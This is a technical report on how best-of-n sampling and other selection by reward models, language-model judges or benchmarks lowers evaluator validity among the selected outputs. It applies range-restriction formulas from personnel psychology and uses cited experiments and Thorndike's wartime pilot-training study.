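# How much selection pressure an AI evaluation can bear before its validity collapses

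## The pool, the evaluator and the selection

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, some better than others. Developers often generate more answers, or train more versions of a model, than they need and keep whichever scores highest on some measure of quality. A measure that agrees well with true quality across a large collection of outputs may agree much less well among the few that score highest, which are the only ones developers keep. Industrial-organizational psychologists have worked on the same problem in employment tests for about a century, and much of their mathematics also applies to AI evaluation.

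In this report, the pool is the full set of candidates before any selection. The evaluator is whatever produces the scores used to choose among them. The criterion is the quality we want, or the best available measure of it, and we check the evaluator against it.

### What gives the scores, and what people do with them

One common evaluator is the reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) requires only that, for a fixed prompt, answers with higher numbers be preferable to answers with lower ones. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person preferred one of the two. The training fits only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing.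 Comparing a score of 3 on one prompt with a score of 5 on another may therefore reveal little about which answer is better.

A language-model judge needs no special training. The developer gives an ordinary language model grading instructions, a question and one or more answers, and the model returns a score or a verdict. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and a model's score is usually the share it answers correctly. Human raters can also be evaluators, when their ratings decide what to keep.

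The simplest way to select on such scores is best-of-n, which draws n answers to one prompt, scores each, and returns the highest-scoring one. This does not change the model itself. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computing power on a query, often use related techniques. Choosing among models works the same way. A laboratory trains several versions and keeps the one that does best on the few evaluations it has decided to follow.

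Reinforcement learning goes further by training the model against the score. The model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This often repeats for thousands of rounds, and each round changes the pool of answers that the next round will score. Rejection sampling lies between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Developers draw perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt, keep the highest-scoring ones, and train the model on those.

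### Ten scored answers

In this invented example, a model writes ten answers to one prompt. A judge scores them from 1 to 10, and a panel of experts ranks them from 1 (worst) to 10 (best). We treat the experts' ranking as the answers' true order of quality.

| Answer | Judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 |
| B | 9 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 3 |
| D | 7 | 9 |
| E | 6 | 5 |
| F | 5 | 4 |
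| G | 4 | 6 |
| H | 3 | 2 |
| I | 2 | 8 |
| J | 1 | 1 |

A correlation measures how closely the relationship between two sets of numbers follows a straight line. It runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). An evaluator's validity coefficient, r, is the correlation between its scores and the criterion in a stated group of candidates. Here r is .50 across all ten answers but .28 among the five with the highest scores, A to E.

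The judge grades good answers about as accurately as poor ones. The squared gaps between score and quality add up to 40 in the upper half of the table and 42 in the lower, and the correlation in the lower half is also low, at .22. But the scores are less spread out among the top five, where they differ by at most four points, compared with up to nine in the whole set. Errors of the same size therefore obscure more of the difference between answers. Psychologists call this narrowing range restriction and measure it by u, the standard deviation of scores among those selected divided by that in the pool, or by its inverse, U. Here the standard deviation falls from 2.9 to 1.4, so u is .49.

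Ten evenly spaced scores exaggerate the effect a little. *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance* (Dunbar and Linn, 1991) gives a u of .60 when selection keeps the top half of a large pool with bell-shaped scores. A validity of .50 then falls to .33, or to .23 if selection keeps only the top tenth. A short formula gives both reduced validities from r and u alone.

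Selection still helped, as the top five have an average quality of 6.8, against 5.5 for all ten. Best-of-10 would return answer A, with a quality of 7, which is 1.5 points above the pool's average. Gain is this difference measured in pool standard deviations, here about half. An evaluator that ranked perfectly would have returned B, 4.5 points above the average, so the judge achieved a third of the possible gain. This share is called recovery. A single prompt is weak evidence, because by chance the judge might have scored B or C highest instead. Gain and recovery become informative when averaged over many prompts.

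Validity is also different from reliability, the correlation between two independent readings of the same candidates by the same kind of evaluator. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), four language-model judges scored the same 250 answers, and their scores correlated with one another at .86 to .90. Agreement with human annotators was .82. Both figures come from a sample with 50 answers from each fifth of the score scale. If most answers in a pool have similar scores, a sample like this has a wider range than the pool, so its correlations will be higher than the pool's, which is the reverse of range restriction.

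High reliability does not guarantee validity. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, point out that a judge that always returned "the first answer is better" would agree with itself perfectly. Two of the 21 judges they tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came close to this pattern. Both repeated their own verdicts with a reliability of at least .95, yet the share of wins for the answer in a given position differed from an even split by 19 and 13 percentage points, respectively.

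### From n to a selection ratio

The selection ratio, α, is the share of the pool that selection keeps, so a smaller ratio means stronger selection. Keeping five of ten answers is a ratio of 50%, and keeping one of 100 is roughly 1%. Results from hiring, where the ratio is standard, can therefore be applied to best-of-n.

Picking the highest-scored of 100 answers only roughly matches picking from the top 1% of everything the model could produce for that prompt, because the 100 answers are a random sample. The highest-scored answer belongs to the true top 1% about 63% of the time (1 − .99^100). Its rank among all possible answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, averages .990, compared with .995 for the top 1% as a whole.

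Even so, with moderate values of n, the selected answers often come from the very top of the ranking. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) note in *Whether or Where?* that with n at 64, about half of all winners come from above the 99th percentile of scores. A fault that affects only that top percentile can therefore spoil a large share of the answers users receive while barely changing an average over the whole pool.

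### Why hiring came first

An employer who wants to know whether a test predicts job performance needs each person's test score and some later record of their performance. Rejected applicants have no such record, as Bakhos, Elíasdóttir and colleagues remark of Amazon's own hiring in *Inverse propensity weighting for evaluating employee assessments*, so the employer can check the test only on the people it hired. If the test helped to choose them, their scores fall in a narrower range than those of all applicants, and the test looks less predictive than it is. Karl Pearson published the first corrections for this effect in 1903.

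The distortion can even reverse which of two tests looks better. Dunbar and Linn give an example of two tests whose validities among all applicants are .50 and .45. The employer hires the top half of applicants on the better test. Among those hired, the better test correlates .33 with performance and the other .35, so an employer who trusted these figures would switch to the worse test. The reversal occurs because selecting on a test narrows the range of its own scores most (direct restriction). Scores on a second test that is correlated with the first narrow less (indirect restriction), so its validity falls less.

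AI developers have an advantage here because they still have the discarded answers and can have them graded. The difficulty returns when developers skip the expense of grading them and check an evaluator only on outputs that already passed a filter, such as the answers that users saw.

### Three things "collapse" may mean

Lambert traces this use of "collapse" to the economist Charles Goodhart, who held that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when people use it for control. Writers on AI evaluation apply the word to three situations that call for different responses.

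In the mildest form of collapse, scores correlate only weakly with true quality among the selected candidates. Selection narrows the range, which lowers the correlation somewhat for every imperfect evaluator. The scores no longer separate the selected candidates well from one another, but those candidates may still be much better than the pool as a whole.

At a plateau, stronger selection no longer improves the chosen answer, although better answers remain in the pool. A plateau is easy to confuse with ordinary diminishing returns, which occur even with a perfect evaluator but still bring small gains. For example, the best of 20 answers is only slightly better than the best of 10. Gui and colleagues show that a plateau can occur when large evaluator errors are somewhat more common than they would be under a bell curve.

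A reversal occurs when stronger selection lowers quality. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes a simple case in which correct answers score higher on average than wrong ones, but the wrong answers' scores vary more. With two or three candidates, the higher average usually decides the winner, and accuracy improves. With very many, the winner has an extreme score, and most extreme scores belong to wrong answers, so accuracy falls towards zero. Gui and colleagues produced a reversal in practice by giving a reward model mathematics answers without the questions. Accuracy was highest at n = 4 and about six percentage points lower at n = 256. When they restored the questions, they found no statistically supported decline. In their wider tests on public data, reversals were rare and all occurred in code generation.

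The quality curve, Q(p), helps distinguish these cases. It gives the average criterion value of candidates at score rank p, where 0 is the lowest rank and 1 the highest. As n grows, best-of-n draws its winners from closer to p = 1, so the effect of further selection depends on the curve's shape there. If the curve is still rising, further selection improves quality, however small the correlation among the selected candidates has become. If it is flat, quality has reached a plateau. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n can lose quality as n grows only if the curve turns downward somewhere. A validity coefficient, r, for the whole pool doesn't show which case applies, since two evaluators with the same r may have quite different curves in the top percentile.

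### A judge with a validity of .50

In a simple example, a developer samples n answers to each prompt and returns the one that a language-model judge scores highest. Before selection, the judge's scores for answers to the same prompt correlate .50 with true quality. The developer wants to know how large n can safely be.

A validity of .50 means that the scores account for a quarter of the variation in quality (.50 squared). Common hiring methods have lower average validities. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports figures for them, and the structured interview ranks highest, with an average of .42.

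However, .50 may be too high for a judge working within one prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. The correlation was .47 across all prompts and answers, but it was .27 once Landesberg removed the differences between prompts. The .27 is the within-prompt correlation, which corresponds to the developer's .50.

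To set a limit on n, or on any other form of selection, the developer has to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. How well do the scores track quality among the candidates the evaluator must actually choose between?
2. How far does that correlation fall among the candidates that selection keeps?
3. How much quality does selection add all the same?
4. If the only validity figure comes from outputs that had already passed a selection, what would it be in the full pool?
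5. Are the evaluator's largest errors of the kind the formulas assume, or do bad answers crowd into the top ranks?
6. At what number of candidates does the next one stop being worth drawing?
7. Do the candidates change in response to the evaluator, as a model does in training?
8. If the candidates are whole models with scores bunched near the maximum, can the benchmark still tell them apart?
9. If it cannot, what sort of test would?

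## Measuring validity among the candidates the evaluator must choose between

A common way to validate a judge is to have it score answers to many prompts, collect reference ratings for the same answers, and compute one correlation over all of them. Best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, and these are very few of the comparisons that affect the correlation. The correlation also rises when the judge scores answers to easy prompts above answers to hard ones.

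An invented example shows how misleading this can be. One prompt has two answers with true qualities of 8 and 9, which the judge scores 9 and 8. A harder prompt has two answers with true qualities of 2 and 3, which the judge scores 3 and 2. The correlation across all four answers is .95, yet best-of-2 returns the worse answer for both prompts.

### Prompt averages and candidate deviations

Any score is the average score for its prompt plus the answer's deviation from that average. The criterion splits in the same way. Raising a prompt's average raises all its answers' scores equally and doesn't change which one wins, so best-of-n depends only on the deviations. The within-prompt correlation is the correlation between the judge's deviations and the criterion's. In the invented case, the judge's prompt averages match the true ones (8.5 and 2.5), but its deviations are the true ones with the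 signs reversed. The between-prompt correlation is therefore 1 and the within-prompt correlation is −1.

The overall correlation mixes the two:

overall r = between-prompt r × √(B_J × B_C) + within-prompt r × √(W_J × W_C)

B_J and B_C are the shares of the judge's and the criterion's variance that lie between prompts, and W_J and W_C are the shares that lie within prompts. In the invented case, 97% of both variances lies between prompts, so perfect agreement between prompts far outweighs perfect disagreement within them.

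Researchers in machine translation met this problem early, because they check automatic quality metrics against human ratings of many systems' translations of the same text. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) distinguish a single correlation over all translations from the average of separate correlations for each source segment. The Workshop on Machine Translation, which compares such metrics every year, traditionally used the average. It switched to the single correlation in 2021 and reported both in 2022.

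Pooling can hide a metric's inability to choose between translations, as *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) shows. One of the 26 metrics it compared on English-to-German translation uses only the source text, so it gives every translation of a segment the same score, and its correlation within segments is 0. Its overall correlation was still .26, which ranked thirteenth and was higher than the .15 of BLEU, a long-established measure of word overlap with a reference translation.

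One way to compute a within-prompt figure is to average a separate correlation for each prompt, but this is noisy when each prompt has only a few answers. DiIanni and Deutsch describe a segment where every translation is perfect except for one trivial error, which then counts as an extreme outlier. They prefer to take the score differences between all pairs within a segment, pool these across segments, and compute a single correlation. If every prompt has the same number of answers, this gives the same result as Landesberg's method of pooling the deviations. Both pooled methods remain sensitive to a single extreme value, so plotting the data first is worthwhile.

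### An experiment with 5,000 prompts

In Landesberg's main experiment, each of the 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts had four candidate answers. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model generated two with the same instructions and a third with different instructions, and a larger Llama model generated the fourth. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared each score with the answer's stored reference label.

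The overall correlation of .47 is close to the level that Landesberg says many teams accept as safe. The within-prompt correlation was .27 (95% interval .23 to .30). Recovery was only 21% when the judge's favourite answer was returned. The judge picked the best answer on 31.6% of prompts, compared with roughly 25% for a random pick among four.

Most of the gap arises because the judge's scores and the reference labels both vary mainly between prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. With these shares, the formula above attributes about .41 of the overall .47 to agreement about prompts and about .06 to agreement about answers to the same prompt. Best-of-4 chooses among answers to the same prompt, so it cannot use the agreement about prompts, which accounts for nearly seven-eighths of the overall correlation.

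Recalibrating the scores can widen the gap between overall correlation and recovery. Landesberg applied an order-preserving calibration to the scores of five judges. Their overall correlations rose by 23% on average, but recovery barely moved because the calibration left the choice of answer almost unchanged.

### Tied scores

The GPT-5 judge used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores. It gave both answers to the same prompt the same score in 67% of pairs, while the reference labels tied in only 16%.

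Ties do most harm at the top of the ranking, where they leave the choice to chance. Landesberg reports that on 99% of prompts the highest-scoring answer shared its score with at least one other. In an example from the same paper, four answers have qualities of .90, .70, .69 and .68. If a judge gives all four the same score, the selected answer will have an average quality of .74, however well the judge's scores separate easy prompts from hard ones.

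Leaving out ties overstates a judge's accuracy. On pairs where neither GPT-5 nor the reference labels gave a tie, the two agreed 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as a coin flip lowers this to 55.2%.

A finer scoring scale may not help much. When Landesberg simulated a judge with continuous scores, rounding them to 20 values reduced recovery by only about three percentage points. In the real experiment, the more likely problem is that GPT-5 gives similar answers the same few scores. In a 500-prompt trial, averaging five scores for each answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%, but accuracy improved by only three points. Asking the judge to compare answers in pairs also breaks most ties, with mixed effects on recovery.

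### Bad answers make a judge look better

Landesberg's dataset also had a fifth answer to each prompt, which the developers of the dataset had made deliberately unhelpful. Adding it changed the results considerably:

| Measure | Four ordinary answers | With the unhelpful answer added |
|---|---|---|
| Overall correlation | .47 | .82 |
| Agreement on pairs without ties | 67.6% | 88.2% |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 67.2% |

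The judge was no better than before at choosing among the ordinary answers, where it still agreed with the reference on 67.6% of untied pairs. But it ranked an ordinary answer above an unhelpful one 98% of the time, and these easy comparisons raised its average agreement, which is another case of range restriction in reverse.

Recovery rose along with the correlation, so reporting recovery instead does not solve the problem. Both figures are specific to the set of candidates tested. A test that pairs good answers with obviously flawed ones can show that a judge notices serious faults, but a developer who samples 16 answers from one capable model mostly needs the judge to distinguish between answers of similar quality.

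### When the overall figure is too low, and when it is the right one

The between-prompt share is smaller in some other datasets than in Landesberg's main one. Landesberg also analysed 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, marked right or wrong. Only 30% of the variance in correctness lay between problems, and the two correlations were closer, at .38 overall and .30 within problems. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, estimated that the between-prompt share of the variance in human helpfulness ratings was 26% in one public dataset, HelpSteer, and about zero in another, HelpSteer2.

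In data like HelpSteer2, the overall correlation can understate a judge's usefulness for best-of-n. For the six main reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested there, 34% to 64% of the variance in scores was between prompts, while the human ratings did not vary between prompts. When B_C is zero, the formula reduces to the within-prompt correlation multiplied by √W_J. At those shares, a reward model with a within-prompt validity of .50 would show an overall correlation of only .30 to .41. The overall correlation can err in either direction, so no fixed discount can convert it into the within-prompt correlation.

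The prompt averages do matter for some kinds of selection, such as when a developer builds a training set by pooling answers to many prompts and keeping the 30% with the highest scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on HelpSteer by subtracting from each score the reward model's average score for other answers to the same prompt. The ranking within every prompt stayed the same, but the average helpfulness of the selected answers fell for all six models, by .07 to .33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A developer who selects across prompts should therefore measure validity across prompts too.

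### How far Landesberg's figures apply

The reference labels are the weakest part of the experiment. Landesberg took them from an existing dataset and acknowledges that they are only proxies for true quality. It appears to be the dataset in Landesberg and Narayan (2025), *Causal Judge Evaluation*, which has the same five sources of answers. The reference labels in that paper are scores from the same version of GPT-5 that Landesberg later used as the judge.

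If the later experiment kept those labels, its within-prompt correlation of .27 compares GPT-5 with itself. The correlation would then be closer to a measure of reliability than of validity, and a poor guide to how well judges agree with people. The split into prompt averages and deviations works the same way whatever the source of the labels.

The candidates also came from different models and instructions, whereas best-of-n usually samples one model repeatedly. Landesberg ran a small pilot of this more common case, in which Llama 3.3 answered each of 24 prompts four times, GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers and GPT-5.2 served as the reference. The overall correlation was .70, the within-prompt correlation was .29 and recovery was 2%. The within-prompt correlation was lower than the overall one, as in the main experiment, but the sample is very small. A standard formula gives a 95% interval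 of roughly .06 to .49 for the within-prompt correlation. Judging by how the intervals widen in the main experiment when fewer prompts have labels, the recovery figure could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points.

### Whose ratings define quality

Even a well-measured correlation depends on who supplied the ratings. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, examined this with SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote of the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Narayanan had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model score the same summaries and compared its scores separately with the experts' average ratings and the crowdworkers' average ratings.

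| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | .57 | .03 | .04 | .63 |
| Consistency | .61 | .03 | .01 | .63 |
| Fluency | .43 | .03 | .05 | .62 |
| Relevance | .59 | .07 | .07 | .61 |

These are overall correlations, across all articles. A developer would conclude that the judge was fairly good if they had only the expert ratings, but useless if they had only the crowd ratings. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, so a weak judge does not explain the difference. Across six judge models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from .13 to .55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between .02 and .05.

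Random answering by the crowdworkers does not explain it either, since they agreed well with one another. The reliability of their average coherence rating was .83, compared with .79 for the experts. Psychologists often correct a validity coefficient for noise in the criterion by dividing it by the square root of the criterion's reliability. Here the correction raises the judge's correlation with the experts from .57 to .64, and its correlation with the crowdworkers from .030 to .033. The correction adjusts only for inconsistency in the ratings, so it cannot reveal that consistent raters were measuring something else.

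Narayanan split the variance in the ratings to find out what the crowdworkers had measured. Differences between systems explained about 1% of the variance in the crowdworkers' ratings, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. Differences between articles explained 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowdworkers' ratings, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Narayanan concludes that the crowdworkers responded to features shared by all the summaries of an article.

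That can only be part of the answer, because most of the variance is between summaries of the same article, and the crowdworkers' ratings were too consistent for that variance to be mainly noise. They agreed on something specific to each summary that was unrelated to the system that wrote it or to the experts' ratings. Narayanan does not identify the cause. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts rated the summaries a second time after seeing one another's first ratings. A recording error that matched ratings to the right article but the wrong summary would also produce a pattern much like this one.

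SummEval is probably an extreme case. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers text-coding tasks from 14 papers and measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Average agreement with the human coders was .33 for language models and .20 for crowdworkers, and the models agreed with the coders more than the crowdworkers did in 11 of the 14 papers. Crowdworkers in these tasks did share some of the coders' standard, but a judge's apparent validity would still have depended on which of the two groups it was compared with.

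Experts also disagree with each other. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, removed part of the user's last message from health conversations and asked whether models' replies dealt appropriately with the gap. On 50 replies, one independent clinician approved 52% and another 70%, while four language-model judges approved between 66% and 84%. All four judges look too lenient compared with the first clinician, but the strictest looks slightly too severe compared with the second. The judges agreed moderately well with one another, but Afrasyab notes that judges can share the same errors.

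The wording of the instructions matters too. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared two newer judges with the SummEval experts. Alpha ranged from .48 to .64 on three of the qualities but was negative on fluency, at −.42 and −.11. The judges' fluency instructions called for text without formatting problems, and SummEval's summaries are entirely in lower case, so the judges may have penalised the missing capitals while the experts ignored them.

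Alpha also counts a uniform penalty as disagreement, although taking one point off every answer would not change which answer wins. A developer who plans to use best-of-n should therefore check how a judge ranks answers to the same prompt before rejecting it for a low alpha or accepting it for a high one.

### How to audit a judge

An audit should reproduce the choice the judge will make in use. For best-of-n, the developer should draw prompts at random from real traffic and sample several answers to each from the deployed model, with its usual settings. The sample should include answers that a filter would normally remove only if the judge scores answers before the filter runs. Adding answers from weaker models would make the test easier than the real task.

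Collecting more answers per prompt puts more of the labels' information towards the within-prompt correlation, but the same budget then covers fewer prompts, and a result from a few prompts may not hold for others. Estimating each prompt's average uses up the equivalent of one label per prompt, so the share left for the correlation is half with two answers per prompt and three-quarters with four.

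Four answers to each of 300 prompts, or 1,200 labelled answers, is a reasonable starting point. If the true within-prompt correlation is .50, a standard formula gives a margin of error of about ±.05. Landesberg's interval was about twice as wide as this formula would predict, so ±.10 is a safer expectation. Estimating recovery takes more data, since Landesberg's 95% interval for it still ran from 17% to 29% with labels for about 490 prompts.

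Smaller audits can check whether a judge's average score for a model or set of instructions is biased. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels for each. Errors on individual answers largely cancel in an average over many prompts, but not when the judge has to choose one answer to a single prompt.

The developer should decide whose judgement counts before collecting labels. Customers may be the right raters for tone, and specialists for medical accuracy. If two groups are both plausible, both should rate a shared subset of the answers so the developer learns early whether they want the same thing. Raters should not see the judge's scores. At least two people from each group should rate some of the same answers so the developer can measure reliability, and the developer should keep every individual rating. Narayanan reviewed 13 datasets that researchers use to validate judges, and only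 SummEval had the data needed to compare two panels item by item. If a language model supplies some of the labels, it should not be the model under test, and people should check a sample of its labels.

The results should include:

- the within-prompt correlation, with an interval that comes from resampling whole prompts, since answers to the same prompt are not independent
- the overall correlation, and the share of variance between prompts for both the judge and the raters
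- the percentage of tied pairs, and of prompts with a tie for the highest score
- recovery, and how often the judge picks the best answer, for a stated number of candidates
- who the raters were, what instructions they had and how well they agreed

With four labelled answers per prompt, a developer can measure recovery directly only up to best-of-4. A developer who plans to use best-of-64 has to predict recovery beyond best-of-4 from the within-prompt correlation or label many more answers for some prompts.

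## Predicting how far the correlation falls among the selected

An audit measures a judge's within-prompt correlation across the full pool of answers a model gives. Without collecting more labels, a developer can predict how far this correlation will fall among the answers that selection keeps. The developer needs only the correlation in the pool and u, the ratio of the selected scores' standard deviation to the pool's.

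### Deriving the formula

It helps to rescale the scores and the quality ratings so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the pool. The derivation then makes two assumptions, which Thorndike (1947), in *Problems and Techniques*, states for a more general case. Average quality rises with the score in a straight line, and quality varies equally widely around that line at every score. In symbols:

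quality = r × score + error

When r is .50, answers that score one standard deviation above the mean are, on average, half a standard deviation above the mean in quality. The total variance of quality is 1. The scores account for r² of it (.25), and the errors for the remaining 1 − r² (.75).

Now suppose the developer keeps only the answers that score above some cutoff. The variance of the scores falls from 1 to u². The line has the same slope as before, so the scores now account for r²u² of the variance in quality. The variance of the errors is still 1 − r², because the developer chose by score alone and the errors are equally large at every score. A squared correlation is the share of variance that the line accounts for, so among the selected answers:

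r'² = r²u² / (1 − r² + r²u²)

Taking the square root gives the formula for direct restriction:

r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the developer keeps the top half of a large pool, u is about .60. The scores then contribute .25 × .60², or .09, to the variance, while the errors still contribute .75. The scores' share drops from 25% to 11%, and the correlation from .50 to .33.

For the ten answers in the first section, validity was .50, and u was .49 for the top five. The formula gives a correlation of .28 among those five, which matches their actual correlation. With so few answers, a match this close is partly luck. Thorndike gives the inverse of this formula, which estimates validity in the pool from validity measured among the selected.

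### From the selection ratio to u

If the developer has the scores, the best way to find u is to compute it from the two standard deviations. To plan ahead, the developer can estimate u from the selection ratio, α, by assuming that scores in the pool are normally distributed.

The first step is to find the cutoff, z, that a share α of the curve lies above. The average score of the selected answers, λ, is the height of the curve at z divided by α. The spread then follows from:

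u² = 1 − λ(λ − z)

For the top 10%, z is 1.28 and the curve's height there is .1755, so λ is 1.755. This gives a u² of .17 and a u of .41. Putting u into the formula for direct restriction gives these correlations:

| Share kept | u | r = .30 | r = .50 | r = .70 | r = .90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | .60 | .19 | .33 | .51 | .78 |
| Top 10% | .41 | .13 | .23 | .37 | .65 |
| Top 1% | .31 | .10 | .18 | .29 | .54 |
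| Top 0.1% | .26 | .08 | .15 | .25 | .47 |

The correlation falls quickly at first and then slowly. For the judge with a validity of .50, discarding the lower half of the answers lowers the correlation by .17, while tightening selection from the top 1% to the top 0.1% lowers it by only .03. Under the formula, the correlation never collapses suddenly, and it stays above zero as long as the selected answers differ in score.

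Better evaluators also keep a larger share of their validity. In the top 1%, a judge with a validity of .90 in the full pool keeps 60% of it, while one with a validity of .30 keeps about a third. At .90 the errors are small, so the scores can lose much of their spread before the errors outweigh the spread that remains. A developer who wants a correlation of .50 within the top 1% needs a judge with a validity of about .88 in the full pool.

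Best-of-n keeps only one answer per prompt, and a correlation can't be computed from one answer. A developer can still collect the winners from many prompts, subtract each prompt's average score from its winner's score, do the same for quality, and correlate the results. Winners vary more in score than the top slice of a pool does, because some prompts happen to produce a lower-scoring winner than others. For the best of 100 normally distributed scores, u is .43, compared with .31 for the top 1%. The judge's correlation would be about .24 among such winners and .18 in the top 1%.

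Correlations this low are easy to mistake for zero. A developer needs about 240 labelled answers to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of .18 from zero, compared with about 30 for a correlation of .50. A small check on selected answers can therefore make a judge look useless when it is performing as its validity in the pool predicts.

### The pilot-training experiment

During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces sent men to pilot training regardless of their test scores to find out how selection affects validity. Thorndike describes the experiment in a chapter of *The Classification Program*, edited by DuBois (1947).

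Applicants normally had to pass two screens. The first, a Qualifying Examination, turned away between a quarter and a half of them at different times. The second was a set of classification tests, which psychologists combined into a "pilot stanine", a score from 1 to 9. The army already had formulas for estimating how rejected men would have performed, but Thorndike gives three reasons for collecting real results. Real results would convince laypeople more than calculations would, they would let statisticians check their assumptions, and the formulas did not yet fully cover cases such as successive screens.

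From August to October 1943, about ten examining boards across the country offered applicants a chance to skip the usual college programme and start flying sooner. Volunteers had to be 18 to 27, pass a physical examination and have no criminal record. The boards accepted them regardless of their scores on the Qualifying Examination, and 1,311 men joined the experiment.

The men took the usual tests, but the army left their stanines out of their service records, so their flying schools did not know who had scored well. The men also trained alongside candidates who had passed both screens. These precautions protected the criterion, because instructors might have let known scores influence who passed, or held a class of only weak candidates to a lower standard.

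About 20% of the group graduated. None of the 150 men with a pilot stanine of 1 graduated, and only 16 of the 291 with a stanine of 2 or 3 did. Among the 98 men whose stanine was 8 or 9 after a bonus for flying experience, only 15 dropped out because of poor flying or fear, or at their own request.

Thorndike then compared the tests' validity in the whole group with their validity among the men who would have qualified under the strict standards at the end of the war. These men had passed the Qualifying Examination and had a pilot stanine of at least 7.

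| Test | Whole group (1,036 men) | Would have qualified (136 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot stanine | .64 | .18 |
| General Information | .46 | .20 |
| Instrument Comprehension | .45 | .27 |
| Mechanical Principles | .44 | .03 |
| Complex Coordination | .40 | −.03 |
| Arithmetic Reasoning | .27 | .18 |
| Finger Dexterity | .18 | .00 |

The stanine was by far the best predictor in the whole group. Among the qualified men, it looked no better than Arithmetic Reasoning and worse than two of the tests that went into it. A psychologist with records for only those 136 men might have replaced the stanine with Instrument Comprehension, the mistake Dunbar and Linn illustrated with their example of two hiring tests. As Thorndike notes, the qualified group is too small for the exact figures to be reliable, but the falls are large and affect every test.

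The formula predicts much of the fall in the stanine's validity. Keeping the top 13% of a normal distribution gives a u of .43 and a predicted validity of .34, well above the observed .18. But stanines are whole numbers, and most of the men with a stanine of at least 7 had exactly 7, so their scores varied less than a normal distribution implies. The distribution of stanines in Thorndike's chapter gives a u of about .34, which lowers the prediction to .27. With 136 men, the remaining difference of .09 could easily be chance. A language-model judge that uses only a few different scores creates the same problem, so its u should also be calculated from the actual scores.

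These correlations are not quite the kind the formula assumes. The outcome was pass or fail, so the psychologists used biserial correlations, which estimate how closely a test would track flying ability if that ability were measured on a continuous scale and followed a bell curve. Thorndike warns that a criterion cannot meet the conditions for a biserial correlation in the selected group and also meet the formula's conditions in the whole group. The comparison is therefore only a rough check on the formula.

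A milder screen reduced validity less. Among the men who had passed only the Qualifying Examination, about 58% of the group, the validity of General Information for the early stages of training fell from .46 to .35. The validity of Rudder Control, a coordination test that correlated only .22 with the examination, stayed at .40. In general, the more closely a test correlated with the examination, the more validity it lost.

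An officer also spent about three months tracing 31 men whose results had contradicted their stanines. Good or considerate instructors seemed to have helped about two-thirds of the men who graduated despite low stanines, and poor or unsympathetic ones seemed to have contributed to perhaps a third of the failures among men with high stanines. Motivation mattered in both groups. These are the officer's interpretations after the fact, but they suggest that the "error" in the formula included differences in instruction and motivation. Choosing men with similar stanines does not make their instructors or their motivation more alike.

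### Reliability among the selected

Selection also lowers an evaluator's agreement with itself. Suppose a judge scores the same answers twice, and the two sets of scores correlate .90 in the pool. Then 90% of the variance in each set is stable and 10% is random noise. The stable part reflects whatever the judge responds to consistently, which may not be quality.

The developer keeps the answers in the top 1% on a first reading and has the judge score them twice more. To predict how well the two fresh readings will agree, we need to know how much the stable part still varies:

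1. The stable part rises by .90 for each point on the first reading. Among the selected answers, the variance of the first reading is u², or .097, so this contributes .81 × .097, or .078.
2. The first reading does not determine the stable part completely. The remaining variance is .90 − .81, or .09, and selection does not change it.
3. The stable part therefore has a variance of .168 among the selected answers.
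4. Each fresh reading adds its own noise of .10, for a total of .268.

The correlation between the two fresh readings is .168 divided by .268, or .63. The judge is as noisy as before, but the answers now differ less in what it measures.

The first reading correlates even less with a fresh one, at .54, the figure in the earlier table for an r of .90 and the top 1%. Selection narrowed the range of the first reading itself, including its noise, and many of the answers were chosen partly because of a lucky score.

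Checking reliability among the selected answers requires fresh scores, and reusing the scores that made the selection is the most misleading approach. Suppose the developer scores every answer twice, keeps the top 1% by average score, and then correlates the two original scores among the answers kept. The correlation will be only about .30, while two fresh scores of the same answers would correlate at about .57. The selected answers have similar averages, so when one of an answer's original scores is unusually high, the other tends to be lower.

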